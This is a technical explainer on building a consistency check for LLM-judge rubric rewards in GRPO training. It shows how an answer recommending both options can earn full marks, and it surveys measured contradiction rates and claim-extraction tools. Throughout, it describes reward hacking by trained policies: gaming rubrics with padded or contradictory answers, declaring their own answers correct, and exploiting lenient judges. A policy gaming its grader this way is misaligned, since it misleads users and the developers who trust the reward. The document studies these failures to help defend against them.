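# Checking a single answer for contradictory claims as part of a training grader

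## Why a contradictory answer can earn full marks, and what the check does

Developers of language models often finish training with reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to prompts. A grader gives each answer a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can do the grading by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running tests. No such program can grade business advice or medical explanations, so developers commonly use a second language model, called the judge, with a checklist specific to the prompt, called a rubric. Each rubric item is a criterion with a weight, and the judge marks it as met or not met.

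A consistency check is an extra component of a training grader. It looks for claims within a single answer that cannot all be true, so that the grader can withhold credit when it finds them. One reason to add it is that rubrics mostly give credit for what an answer contains, and an answer with two incompatible recommendations usually contains the right one.

### From checklist to reward

The usual formula comes from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Take a prompt $x$ with $k$ rubric items. Let $w_j$ be the weight of item $j$, and let $c_j(x,y)$ be 1 if the judge finds that answer $y$ meets the item and 0 if it does not. The reward is the normalised weighted sum

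$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

Dividing by the total weight puts all prompts on one scale, however many items each has. The rubrics in that work average 7.5 items per question. One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. An item worth 5 points requires the answer to clearly recommend about 150 mEq, and other items cover the formula, the arithmetic and the patient's readings.

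Suppose a user describes an order and asks whether to choose supplier A or B. The rubric gives 4 points for recommending B and 1 point for each of four supporting facts, for a total of 8. Consider three answers that each state all four facts.

- **Answer X** recommends A in its first paragraph and B in its fourth. It scores 8 of 8.
- **Answer Y** recommends A if price decides and B if delivery time decides. It scores 8 if the judge accepts a conditional recommendation of B, and 4 if not.
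- **Answer Z** recommends only A. It scores 4 of 8.

An answer that recommends only B, with the same facts, also scores 8. X therefore earns the same reward as the best answer available, even though a user who reads X still does not know which supplier to call.

X is attractive because the policy writes its answer without access to the rubric. Suppose the rubric favours B with probability $p$. Committing to B then scores $4 + 4p$ points on average, and committing to A scores $4 + 4(1-p)$. Recommending both scores 8 whatever $p$ is, compared with 6 for committing to either one when $p = 0.5$. The advantage almost vanishes if the policy is nearly certain of B, so the formula rewards contradiction most on the questions where the policy is most uncertain.

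### What GRPO does with the score

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and Gunjal and colleagues use, turns these scores into changes in the policy. For each prompt it samples a group of answers and computes their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. It then gives answer $i$ an advantage of

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

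Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Only the comparison with other answers to the same prompt matters, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason for sampling many answers per prompt. If X is in a group with three answers like Z, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.22. X then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58.

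In the basic form of GRPO, every token (word or word fragment) of an answer receives the same advantage, so the update makes X's paragraph recommending A more likely along with its paragraph recommending B. An answer in the same group that recommends only B also gets the same advantage as X, so training does not favor it over X. Ties at full marks are common in practice. *OPD Before RL* (2026) examined one trained model for which all eight answers received full rubric credit in 41.2% of prompt groups, so the rubric could not rank the answers in those groups.

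### Why the judge misses the conflict

A competent judge can read all of answer X and still award 8 points. The answer satisfies the item on recommending supplier B because its fourth paragraph recommends B. It also contains the four facts, and no item concerns the first paragraph.

Rubric writers want each item to be graded separately, and Gunjal and colleagues require that a person or a judge model be able to assess each one in isolation. The judge prompt in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this strictly. The judge grades "ONE criterion" and replies only PRESENT or NOT_PRESENT, so it cannot add that the answer also recommends A.

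Grading all the items in a single call, instead of one at a time, would not solve the problem. A judge that sees both recommendations at once still has to return five verdicts on X, and all five are "met". Catching the contradiction would take a sixth item, which the rubric lacks. Some papers already use a single call, including *Rubric Dropout* (2026) and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The second paper also compared the two arrangements on medical answers that experts had labelled, and found that grading each item separately shifted agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 percentage points. That result fits the reasoning above, but it is weak evidence because the comparison did not target contradictions.

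A rubric writer could add a penalty item, which has a negative weight. *RAR^2* (2026) gives the common convention, in which penalties count in the numerator but not in the denominator. With an item worth −4 for recommending A, answer X drops to 4 of 8, Z drops to 0, and the answer that recommends only B keeps its 8. This works for a choice between two suppliers, where the rubric writer knows the one wrong option. An open question has many wrong positions, and the writer would have to foresee each of them. Gunjal and colleagues found no benefit from such "pitfall" items in their automatically written rubrics. Models trained with and without them both scored 37.2% on a held-out part of HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians. Their explanation is that writing good pitfall items requires anticipating how the model will fail. The penalty could also wrongly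 lower answer Y's score, since a judge that reads too literally will find a recommendation of A in it.

Instead of adding up item scores, the judge can see the whole rubric and give the whole answer one rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and it did better than the weighted sum in their tests. The judge may well mark X down, but the method sets no fixed penalty for a contradiction, and a single rating doesn't show which claims clashed.

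A weighted sum barely penalises bad additions, and this can be measured before any training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unwarranted high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the critical recommendation lowered it by 0.9. A paraphrase that kept the meaning moved the reward by about 1 point, so the effects of the needless test and the deleted advice were no larger than the effect of rewording. The needless test is the experiment's closest match to the first paragraph of answer X, because both add harmful content that no item mentions, without penalty.

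### What training runs have shown so far

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Mahmoud and colleagues studied it for rubric-based rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO on medical and science prompts, then had a panel of three stronger judges from different developers grade the results. One problem was weak training judges. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge in the medical run, the share of newly earned credit that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

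The better judge did not solve the other problem. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without the rubric, judges from the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model gained about one point out of seven on completeness, but lost nearly as much on factual correctness and almost three points on conciseness. Its answers nearly tripled in length.

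Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to how rubrics allocate points. They classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight was on items that reward the presence of something. Items that require the judge to verify correctness carried 3.6%. Their example of such an item is "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions." So rubric writers do sometimes consider contradictions, but an answer that failed every item of this kind would lose less than 4% of its marks on average.

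These results show that rubrics don't penalize some failures. The researchers counted claims and incorrect claims but not conflicts between claims, so the results don't show that the trained answers contradicted themselves. Their main measure would almost certainly have missed answer X, because it counts credit that the panel refuses, and a panel using the same rubric would agree that X recommends B. The judge errors they list are accepting half of a two-part requirement, inferring content that the answer never states, and matching on topic alone. In each case, the answer lacks something the rubric item requires, which isn't true of X.

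*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers a competing explanation for the same reversal, which it reports in a 4-billion-parameter model. With training, the score on the benchmark's ordinary rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on physicians' criteria held out from training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The paper attributes this to summing the items, which lets a policy miss the decision that matters and make up the points with easy items. When the same criteria, word for word, were grouped so that a group counted only if all its criteria held, a third of the loss was recovered. This is good evidence about omissions, but grouping alone would not change the score of answer X, because all five of its items hold.

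Searches of the preprint literature up to early December 2026 found no trained policy that had been shown to write answers like X, asserting incompatible answers for reward. The closest cases come from training models to answer questions with a search tool. In early experiments for *ZeroSearch* (2025), the reward was an exact match with the correct answer, and the policy tended to write very long answers, which raised the chance of including the right one. (A strict match would not reward extra text, so the matching was presumably loose.) The developers switched to an F1 score, which gives credit for overlap with the correct answer but falls as other text is added. *R1-Searcher* (2025) reports long answers with irrelevant material when the reward accepted any answer containing the correct string. In *LongTraceRL* (2026), a variant that gave rubric credit to wrong answers as well as right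 ones pushed the policy toward listing names from the source text that resembled the right one, and the average test score fell from 59.0 to 57.1.

As with answer X, the incentive in these cases is to offer several candidates and get credit for whichever is right. But listing a candidate is weaker than asserting it, because an answer can mention five cities without claiming that each is the capital.

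Other documented exploits are less closely related to contradiction. *OPD Before RL* describes policies that earned credit by declaring their own answers correct, and *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges that give high scores for content that is absent. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a policy with a bonus for variety answered a math problem correctly and then added irrelevant text. It stopped when a reward model scored the entire response, which mildly supports the idea that a grader has to look at more than the part that earns the points.

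GRPO can reinforce a pattern only when the policy samples it and the judge rewards it (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026, *Which Loopholes Get Found?*). The judge rewards answers like X because of the reward formula, but whether policies produce them often enough to matter is an empirical question.

### What counts as a contradiction

"Contradiction" has a strict sense and a looser one, and what a grader flags depends on which it uses. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) define two sentences as contradictory in the strict sense if there is no possible world in which both are true, and in the looser sense if they are extremely unlikely to be true together. "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" contradict each other only in the looser sense, since each could have sold the other a boat. De Marneffe and colleagues chose the looser sense because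 it matches what readers notice.

They also require both sentences to concern the same event. If one sentence says a moon of Pluto is 25 miles in diameter and another says Titan is 5,100 kilometres in diameter, the sentences don't contradict each other, because they describe different moons.

Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) used a broader definition of contradiction in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*. They wanted a chatbot to keep to one character, so they counted two utterances as contradictory if the same person would be unlikely to say both, such as "i'm a lawyer" and "i'm a doctor". They treated the problem as natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling a pair of texts as entailment (the first implies the second), contradiction, or neutral. They acknowledge that comparing pairs misses conflicts that need more than two sentences. For example, any two of "Price should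 decide", "B is cheaper" and "choose A" are compatible, but all three together are contradictory.

A training grader has reason to stay near the strict sense of contradiction. When a tool highlights discrepancies for an analyst, a doubtful flag takes a moment to review, but in training it lowers the reward for a sound answer, and the policy learns from that. However, a strict reading that ignores the prompt would miss the contradiction in answer X, because a buyer could in principle split the order between the suppliers. The user asked which one to choose, so "choose A" and "choose B" exclude each other. The check therefore has to read the claims together with the question they answer.

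Attribution matters as well. De Marneffe and colleagues deliberately count conflicting reports as contradictions, such as eyewitnesses saying a man had jumped a ticket barrier and leaked documents suggesting that he walked in casually. That suits an analyst comparing sources, but it is wrong for a grader, because an answer should be able to say "the supplier promises three days, but customers report two weeks." The grader should therefore compare claims, where a claim is one statement that can be true or false, together with its conditions and its attribution. A contradiction is two or more claims about the same thing, under the same conditions, that cannot all be true.

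By this definition, X contains a contradiction and Y does not. Both of Y's recommendations can be right because each applies under a different condition. Y may be unhelpful if the user cares equally about price and delivery, but that is a gap in the advice rather than a contradiction. Z is also consistent, but it is wrong according to the rubric.

### Checks that answer other questions

Several other techniques are called consistency methods or are used for similar purposes. Each compares different things, and none can replace comparing an answer's claims with one another.

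Measuring agreement across samples means comparing several answers to the same prompt, which takes little extra compute during GRPO because GRPO samples a group anyway. But a policy that writes answer X every time has perfect agreement, while a policy that recommends only A half the time and only B the other half has low agreement even though no single answer contains a conflict. Agreement also doesn't guarantee truth. *DeepSeekMath* reports that the most common result out of 64 samples was right on 60.9% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics.

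A judge can compare the answer with a reference answer written by an expert or a stronger system. Gunjal and colleagues used this method as a baseline, with the judge giving a rating from 1 to 10. If the reference recommends B, the comparison can expose Z. X's rating depends on whether the judge only looks for the reference's recommendation or also objects to the extra one.

Fact checking compares each claim separately with outside sources, so it can catch a false claim that conflicts with nothing else in the answer. It needs documents relevant to the question, which may not exist for a recommendation.

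Rubric writers sometimes test the rubric for consistency instead. The rubric-writing instructions in *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) forbid items that contradict each other and require the reference answer to satisfy all of them. This helps because a rubric that gave credit for both "recommends A" and "recommends B" would require a contradictory answer for full marks, but it doesn't check whether a given answer contradicts itself.

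The consistency check needs the least material of all these checks, only the prompt and the answer, but it is informative mainly when it finds a conflict. If two claims cannot both be true, at least one is false, and the grader can establish this without consulting any source, though it cannot determine which one. Finding no conflict is very little evidence that the claims are true. For example, an answer that recommends B because B delivers in three days is consistent even if B takes three weeks.

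## How often language models contradict themselves, and how this was measured

GRPO can reinforce only what the policy writes, so before building a consistency check a developer needs to know how often the policy contradicts itself. The rate doesn't have to be high to matter. Suppose a share $\rho$ of answers contain a contradiction, independently of one another, and GRPO samples eight answers per prompt. The chance that a group contains at least one contradictory answer is then

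$$1-(1-\rho)^8,$$

which is about 8% when $\rho$ is 1% and about 22% when $\rho$ is 3%. Real contradictions probably cluster on hard prompts, so fewer groups would contain one, but those groups would often contain several.

The most detailed early measurement, from 2023, found contradictions in 17.7% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote. That rate doesn't describe ordinary answers because of how the researchers produced the contradictions. If it did, most ten-sentence answers would contradict themselves.

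### Asking the model for a second sentence

*Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to catch false statements without looking anything up. It relies on the fact that when two statements contradict each other, at least one is false. The method has five steps.

1. The model writes a short encyclopedic description of a person or thing. One description, of the computer scientist William T. Freeman, includes the sentence "He was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States."
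2. A small extraction model finds relations in each sentence and stores each one as a subject, a relation and an object. Here the subject is "He" and the relation is "was born".
3. The first model sees the description up to that point, plus the subject and the relation, and writes a new sentence that fills in the missing object. For Freeman it wrote "He was born in 1960."
4. An analyser model, which may be the same model again, reads both sentences in context, explains whether they conflict, and ends with yes or no.
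5. If they conflict, the analyser rewrites the original sentence without the disputed detail, which leaves "William T. Freeman was born in the United States." After three passes through the text, the procedure deletes any sentence that still conflicts.

In step 3, leaving one blank for the model to fill worked much better than having it rephrase its sentence or continue the text. A model that only rephrases has little room to contradict itself. One that continues the text may change the subject, and sentences about different things can't contradict each other.

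The main test used 360 descriptions: three from each of four models for each of 30 Wikipedia subjects. Three of the researchers labelled the sentence pairs. Two of them worked independently on each sample and then discussed their differences. Their agreement was above 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The table shows the results with ChatGPT as the analyser. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that were contradictory, and recall is the share of contradictory pairs that the analyser flagged.

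| Model that wrote the text | Sentences with a contradiction | Contradictions that online text could not settle | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.7% | 27.5% | 80.1% | 79.7% |
| ChatGPT | 17.7% | 35.2% | 84.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 19.0% | 30.1% | 72.9% | 89.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 22.9% | 20.5% | 74.4% | 83.2% |

All four models date from 2023, so the rates are now only of historical interest. Other findings are more relevant today. Annotators could not resolve 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions using Wikipedia or a web search, so a fact checker that relies on such sources would probably miss them. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both sentences were false. A grader that finds a contradiction therefore can't reject one claim and assume the other is right.

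The share of contradictions detected depended heavily on the analyser. On ChatGPT's text, GPT-4 reached 91.3% precision and 82.1% recall. Vicuna-13B had nearly the same precision, 90.0%, but found only 25.1% of the contradictions. A developer using an analyser like Vicuna-13B would estimate the contradiction rate at about a quarter of its real value.

The procedure also used many tokens. Writing a description took 259 tokens on average. Detection took 79 times as many as writing, or about 20,000, and detection and revision together took 90 times as many as writing. This cost four or five cents per description at 2023 prices, which Mündler and colleagues considered acceptable where trust matters. Total prompt length grows with the square of the number of sentences in the answer, because the prompt for each sentence repeats all the text before it.

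### What the 2023 rates leave out

The sentence giving Freeman's birth year as 1960 was not in the original description. The model wrote it only because the test asked for it, so someone reading the description would have seen one birth date and no contradiction. The 17.7% is therefore the share of ChatGPT's sentences for which the model, asked again at the same point, gave an incompatible answer at least once. It indicates how unsettled the model's knowledge was, but does not directly measure how often a single answer contradicts itself.

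The rate within one answer should usually be lower. When a model returns to a topic in its fourth paragraph, its first paragraph is in its input, so it can repeat the earlier claim. In the test, the sentence it might contradict was not in its input. Training could change this if the reward favours making both claims, as it does for the answer that recommends supplier A in one paragraph and supplier B in another. Mündler and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles only two sentences sampled at the same position in a text. A training grader needs to detect contradictions between different positions, which they leave to future work.

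In their experiment on short factual questions, the analyser flagged contradictions for 18.2% of ChatGPT's answers, and for 12.7% when the model also received retrieved text. The same limit applies here, because these contradictions are also between an answer and a newly sampled alternative.

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) samples many complete responses to one prompt and treats a statement as doubtful if the other responses don't support it. Mündler and colleagues report that their own detector is more accurate, and that methods like SelfCheckGPT need tens of samples while theirs compares two sentences at a time. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) uses a related method, in which a judge receives all the sampled responses in one call and sorts them into groups that agree. Like other measures of agreement across samples, these methods can't detect when a single response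 recommends both A and B.

### Contradictions in the text that users receive

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, come closest to measuring what a training grader would look for. Their benchmark, PatternEval, has 2,415 prompts that each combine an image with a question. They ran 25 models on it, each with and without reasoning before the answer, and had a judge model read only the final response. They gave the judge nearly the same definition of contradiction that a training grader needs, and told it to flag a response only if the response left the contradiction unresolved.

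The judge flagged an average of 2.74% of responses across the 50 combinations of model and mode. Rates ranged from 0.05% for Seed-2.1-Pro with reasoning to 34.49% for Qwen3.5-0.8B with reasoning, and model size accounts for much of this spread. Without reasoning, the rate in the Qwen3.5 family fell from 26.87% at 0.8 billion parameters to 7.62% at 4 billion, 5.13% at 9 billion and 0.91% at 27 billion. GPT-5.5's rate was 0.75% without reasoning and 0.14% with it, and Claude Opus 4.8's rates were 1.18% and 0.44%. Many published experiments with rubric rewards train models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, so their starting rates may be several times those of a frontier model.

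None of these figures measures how often models contradict themselves in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose prompts on which models tend to fail, which raises the figures. The figures also leave out contradictions inside leaked reasoning, which were counted only as leakage. The judge is also unreliable on this label. On a separate set of 2,500 responses that people had labelled, about 54% of its contradiction flags were correct. For strong current models, the evidence suggests a rate around or below 1%, even on difficult image questions. It is unknown how well this estimate applies to long business or medical advice.

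The same work measured two small models before and after GRPO with a reward for correct final answers. The judge flagged contradictions in 12.96% of responses from the 4-billion-parameter model before training and 13.83% after. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 9.65% and 9.91%. With 2,415 prompts, each rate has a standard error of 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, so changes this small could easily be noise. Repetition rose by more than ten points in both models, so the training did affect writing quality. But the reward depended only on the final answer, so asserting a second position elsewhere in the response could not raise it. The experiment therefore doesn't test the incentive a rubric creates.

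Research reports are longer, so they have more claims that can contradict each other. Ma, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *TVIR*, had GPT-5.2 look for factual and logical contradictions in reports that nine research systems wrote on 100 tasks. Average consistency scores ranged from 76.2 to 92.4 out of 100. The scores are based on the number of problems in each report, so they rank the systems but don't show what share of reports contain a contradiction. The system with the best overall score had the worst consistency score. Ma and colleagues suggest that longer and more detailed reports are harder to keep consistent, which is a concern for rubric training because rubrics reward detail. *ReportLogic* (2026) describes details that look plausible where they appear but break a constraint on the whole report. Population shares in different sections that add up to more than 100% would be a conflict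 of this kind, even if no two of the figures contradict each other.

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied the longest texts. It asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used an automated checker to find places where a story broke its own facts, timeline or rules. The average number of errors per story ranged from 0.09 for GPT-5 with reasoning to 0.84 for DOME, a system that writes in several planned steps. Since one story can contain several errors, the checker found errors in at most 9% of GPT-5's stories, which averaged about 9,000 words. The counts also include abandoned plot threads and shifts in style, which are not contradictions.

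For most kinds of factual error in that study, 23% to 31% of the story's length separated the original fact from the passage that contradicted it, so a grader that compared only neighbouring sentences would miss many conflicts. Li and colleagues also measured entropy, which is how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, in two models. The erroneous passages had 12% higher entropy than the text as a whole in one model and 19% higher in the other. Contradictions thus appeared where the models were less certain, and the rubric formula also gives an answer that asserts both options the largest advantage on uncertain questions.

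In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) compared models with human writers. They had models rewrite 207 classic short stories in a modern setting, then ran the same detector on the originals and the rewrites. It flagged continuity errors in 14% of the originals, 27% of the best model's rewrites and 53% of the worst model's. The detector was right on only 74% of a test set in which half the stories had a planted error. That test set counted the unedited originals as error-free, so most of the 14% may be false alarms. The gap between originals and rewrites is better evidence than either number alone, though the modern setting may itself confuse the detector, for instance when a rewrite keeps a talking horse from the original.

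### How often human text conflicts

Wikipedia also contains contradictions, which gives a rough point of comparison for language models. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) built CLAIRE, a system that takes one fact, searches the encyclopedia for passages that might contradict it, and shows them to a person. They drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia. CLAIRE flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of these conflicted with something else in the encyclopedia. The estimated rate is 3.3%, with a margin of 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence. This is a lower bound, since nobody searched by hand for conflicts that CLAIRE missed.

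This study counts a fact as inconsistent if it contradicts any other article. Different people write those articles at different times, so one article will usually contradict itself far less often than it contradicts the rest of Wikipedia. The 3.3% is also a share of facts, while PatternEval's 2.74% is a share of whole responses, so the similar numbers don't show that models and Wikipedia editors are equally consistent.

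The researchers also used CLAIRE to build WikiCollide, a set of 955 facts of which 34.7% are inconsistent. That share is high because they chose facts that were likely to conflict. More than half of the inconsistencies are numerical, and 42% of the numerical ones are off by a single unit, often a year. A developer who counts every small numerical mismatch will get a much higher rate than one who counts only incompatible recommendations, although the recommendations matter more to the reward.

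### Estimating the rate for one's own policy

Published contradiction rates vary widely with model size, answer length and subject, so a developer has to measure the rate for the policy being trained. The sample should consist of answers to the training prompts, generated at the temperature used in training. The simplest measure is the share of answers that contain at least one contradiction. If the true rate is about 3%, estimating it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes roughly 1,100 answers. Finding no contradictions in 300 answers is still compatible with a rate of up to 1%.

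Two people should label each answer independently. For every contradiction, they should copy out both passages and explain why both can't be true, as Li and colleagues required of their annotators. They should also note whether either passage earns credit on the rubric, because conflicting recommendations may account for half the points, while conflicting incidental dates have little effect on the reward.

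Raw agreement between the annotators says very little when contradictions are rare. If each of them flagged a random 3% of answers, they would agree on 94% of the sample without detecting anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. For the two random annotators $\kappa$ is about 0. Good agreement may take several rounds. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts labelled failures in 50 records of AI agents at work, revising their categories between rounds, and reached a kappa of 0.85 in the fifth. The developer should report agreement before the annotators discuss their differences, because afterwards they will agree on nearly everything.

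High agreement doesn't guarantee that people find the contradictions. To test their automated checker, Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories and paid two professional novelists a dollar per story to look for them. The novelists found 17.1%. The checker found 55.0%, and 88.4% of what it flagged was a planted error. Low pay and long texts surely hurt the novelists' results, but human reading alone is clearly not a reliable standard for long answers. Software can help. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same time with CLAIRE than with their usual tools.

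A practical design therefore has a model flag suspicious answers and people confirm or reject the flags, as Semnani and colleagues did. People should also read a random sample of the unflagged answers, since otherwise the result is only a lower bound. Suppose the model flags 100 of 2,000 answers and the annotators confirm 50. They then read 300 of the remaining 1,900 and find that 3, or 1%, are contradictory. This suggests about 19 contradictory answers among all the unflagged ones, so the estimate is $(50+19)/2000$, or about 3.5%. Because it depends partly on 3 cases, the plausible range is wide, from about 2.7% to 5.2%, and reading more unflagged answers is the best way to narrow it. The share of flags that people confirm also depends on how common contradictions are, so precision measured on a test set full of planted errors will not apply to answers where contradictions are rarer.

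The developer should repeat the measurement at several points during training, using the same prompts and instructions, without telling the annotators which stage each answer comes from. The developer should also record answer length each time. Li and colleagues found that errors rise roughly in proportion to length, and rubric training can make answers much longer, so the share of contradictory answers may rise just because each answer contains more claims. Reporting contradictions per thousand words alongside that share distinguishes this effect from a policy that has started to assert both sides. The annotators should also re-check a fresh sample of unflagged answers each time, because a model that detected contradictions well in early answers may miss the forms that appear later.

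## Extracting claims without losing their conditions

A training grader has to check every answer the policy samples for contradictions, and there are far too many for people to read. One way to automate this is to extract a list of claims from each answer and compare them with each other. Fact checkers built most of the tools for this, and they want claims that an outside source could confirm. A consistency check needs different claims, such as the two supplier recommendations in answer X, which an unmodified fact-checking extractor would probably drop. If an extractor kept the recommendations but dropped their conditions, the lists for X and Y would not show how the answers differ.

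### Splitting an answer

The first choice is how small a claim should be. A whole sentence keeps its conditions but may contain more than one claim, as in "Choose A if price decides and B if delivery time decides." Splitting by clause separates the two recommendations but may lose their conditions. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits further, using a language model to generate "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. It's hard to say where splitting should stop. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) points out that one could split a claim about California's plastic bag ban until one reached "California exists."

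Splitting an answer into small claims can also create contradictions that the answer doesn't contain. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." RefChecker, which stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, extracts "France has population of 64.5 million" and puts the year and the exclusion in separate facts. If the answer also gives a higher figure that includes the overseas departments, the list will have two populations for France, and a program comparing them would find a contradiction. A consistency check therefore needs the smallest claims that still include all the conditions under which they hold.

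The extractor should skip text that asserts nothing, such as questions and "Here are some options." Fact-checking extractors skip much more. Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, Claimify, discards advice like "try to use public transportation" and speculation like "this could revolutionize transplantation", because no source can confirm either. The TriQua prompt excludes recommendations and unattributed opinions, and one of its worked examples returns an empty list for a paragraph that condemns a city plan. These exclusions are reasonable in fact checking, but in the supplier example the recommendations carry half the rubric points. Under these rules, X and Y would each be reduced to four facts about the suppliers, with nothing to compare. If the rubric judge credits advice that the extractor skips, GRPO can also reinforce answers that put their incompatible positions into advice.

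Next, the extractor has to replace pronouns and vague references, since a listed claim like "it is cheaper" doesn't identify what is cheaper. Claimify does this in a separate step, which checks whether readers who saw the question and the surrounding text would agree on what a sentence means. If they would, it rewrites the sentence, and if not, it discards it. Discarding avoids false conflicts but lets vague wording escape the check. A wrong guess can be worse. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, an answer lists several medical advances and says of digital health tools that "these technologies" could make care more affordable. One extractor applied that statement to all the advances, including brain mapping and smart pills. If the answer had called brain mapping expensive elsewhere, the extractor would have created a conflict.

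Each claim should also be linked to the passage it came from. The extraction prompt in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which studies medical answers, requires the model to copy the passage behind each claim character for character. A short program can then confirm that the passage appears in the answer. The link also lets the grader check the original wording before lowering a reward, and shows which passage earned credit on the rubric.

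### What the main extractors keep and lose

Metropolitansky and Larson ran Claimify and three other extractors on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o for all four. VeriScore (2024) keeps the modifiers a claim needs and skips sentences it classifies as unverifiable. SAFE (2024) starts from FActScore's splitting prompt and adds missing context in a second step, while DnD splits and adds context in a single prompt. In the table, a claim is faithful if the source sentence, read in context, implies it. Coverage is the share of verifiable information that the claims capture.

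| Extractor | Claims | Faithful | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |

The grader can detect a contradiction only if the extractor captures both sides. If each extractor captured the two sides independently at the rate in the table, Claimify would keep about 77% of contradictory pairs and VeriScore about 31%. These figures apply only to verifiable statements, because the coverage measure gives no credit for extracting advice.

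An extractor that drops a condition should lose marks for faithfulness, because "Choose A if price decides" does not imply "choose A". But Claimify and VeriScore reach 99% on this measure partly by skipping sentences. VeriScore extracted claims from only 40% of the sentences and Claimify from 58%, while DnD, the least faithful, extracted them from 97%. The sentences Claimify skips include those with "could" or "you should", so its score is little evidence of how well it would handle them.

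Medical advice to patients is closer to what a rubric grader reads. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) tested extractors on chatbot answers to patients' questions. One sentence in their data tells the patient that "they may recommend" a specialist if the tests are rare or uncommon. FActScore's prompt turned it into three claims: the tests are rare, the tests are uncommon, and they may recommend a specialist. The recommendation lost its condition, and the condition became two statements of fact. If the answer said elsewhere that the tests are routine, the extracted claims would contradict each other.

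Huang and colleagues labelled every claim from three answers by hand. Of FActScore's 75 claims, 17 had lost a condition or modifier, compared with 4 of 39 from their own extractor, MedScore, and none of 10 from VeriScore. Three answers are too few to estimate the rates, but the claim counts differed in a similar way across 300 answers, where FActScore averaged 28.6 claims per answer, MedScore 13.6 and VeriScore 3.9. VeriScore found no claims in 15% of answers, and it avoids distorting conditional advice mostly by leaving it out. MedScore's prompt has eight worked examples from medical conversation, and it rewrites instructions such as "take ibuprofen" as statements instead of discarding them. A grader that has to compare recommendations needs to keep instructions in the same way.

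More recent extractors record conditions explicitly. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) uses a prompt that puts them in the relation, so that a drug "reduces X when" the patient takes it with food. TriQua adds separate qualifiers labelled as time, place, condition, cause or source, and keeps words like "may" and "not" in the relation. On LongFact, a set of long answers on many subjects, two judge models rated about 98% of TriQua's claims as faithful, compared with 96% to 97% for VeriScore and 91% to 93% for RefChecker. Qualifiers appeared on 39% of TriQua's claims there. This is good evidence that a structured record loses less information than a bare triple, though Liu and colleagues also excluded recommendations.

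Losing a hedge also affects whatever model reads the list next. The clearest demonstration comes from work on AI agents' memory. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two products that condense conversations into stored facts. In ten constructed cases, a user casually mentioned that a colleague, Alice, had become an administrator. Both products stored this as an established fact every time, while a store that kept the original wording never did. Kwon then asked five models to decide on access requests using different versions of the note. They approved 81% of requests when given "Alice's clearance is admin", but between 0% and 40% when given "Alice is probably an admin". The cases were few and artificial, but a grader has the same problem, because the comparing model cannot recover a "probably" that the extractor removed.

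### Answers X and Y, extracted twice

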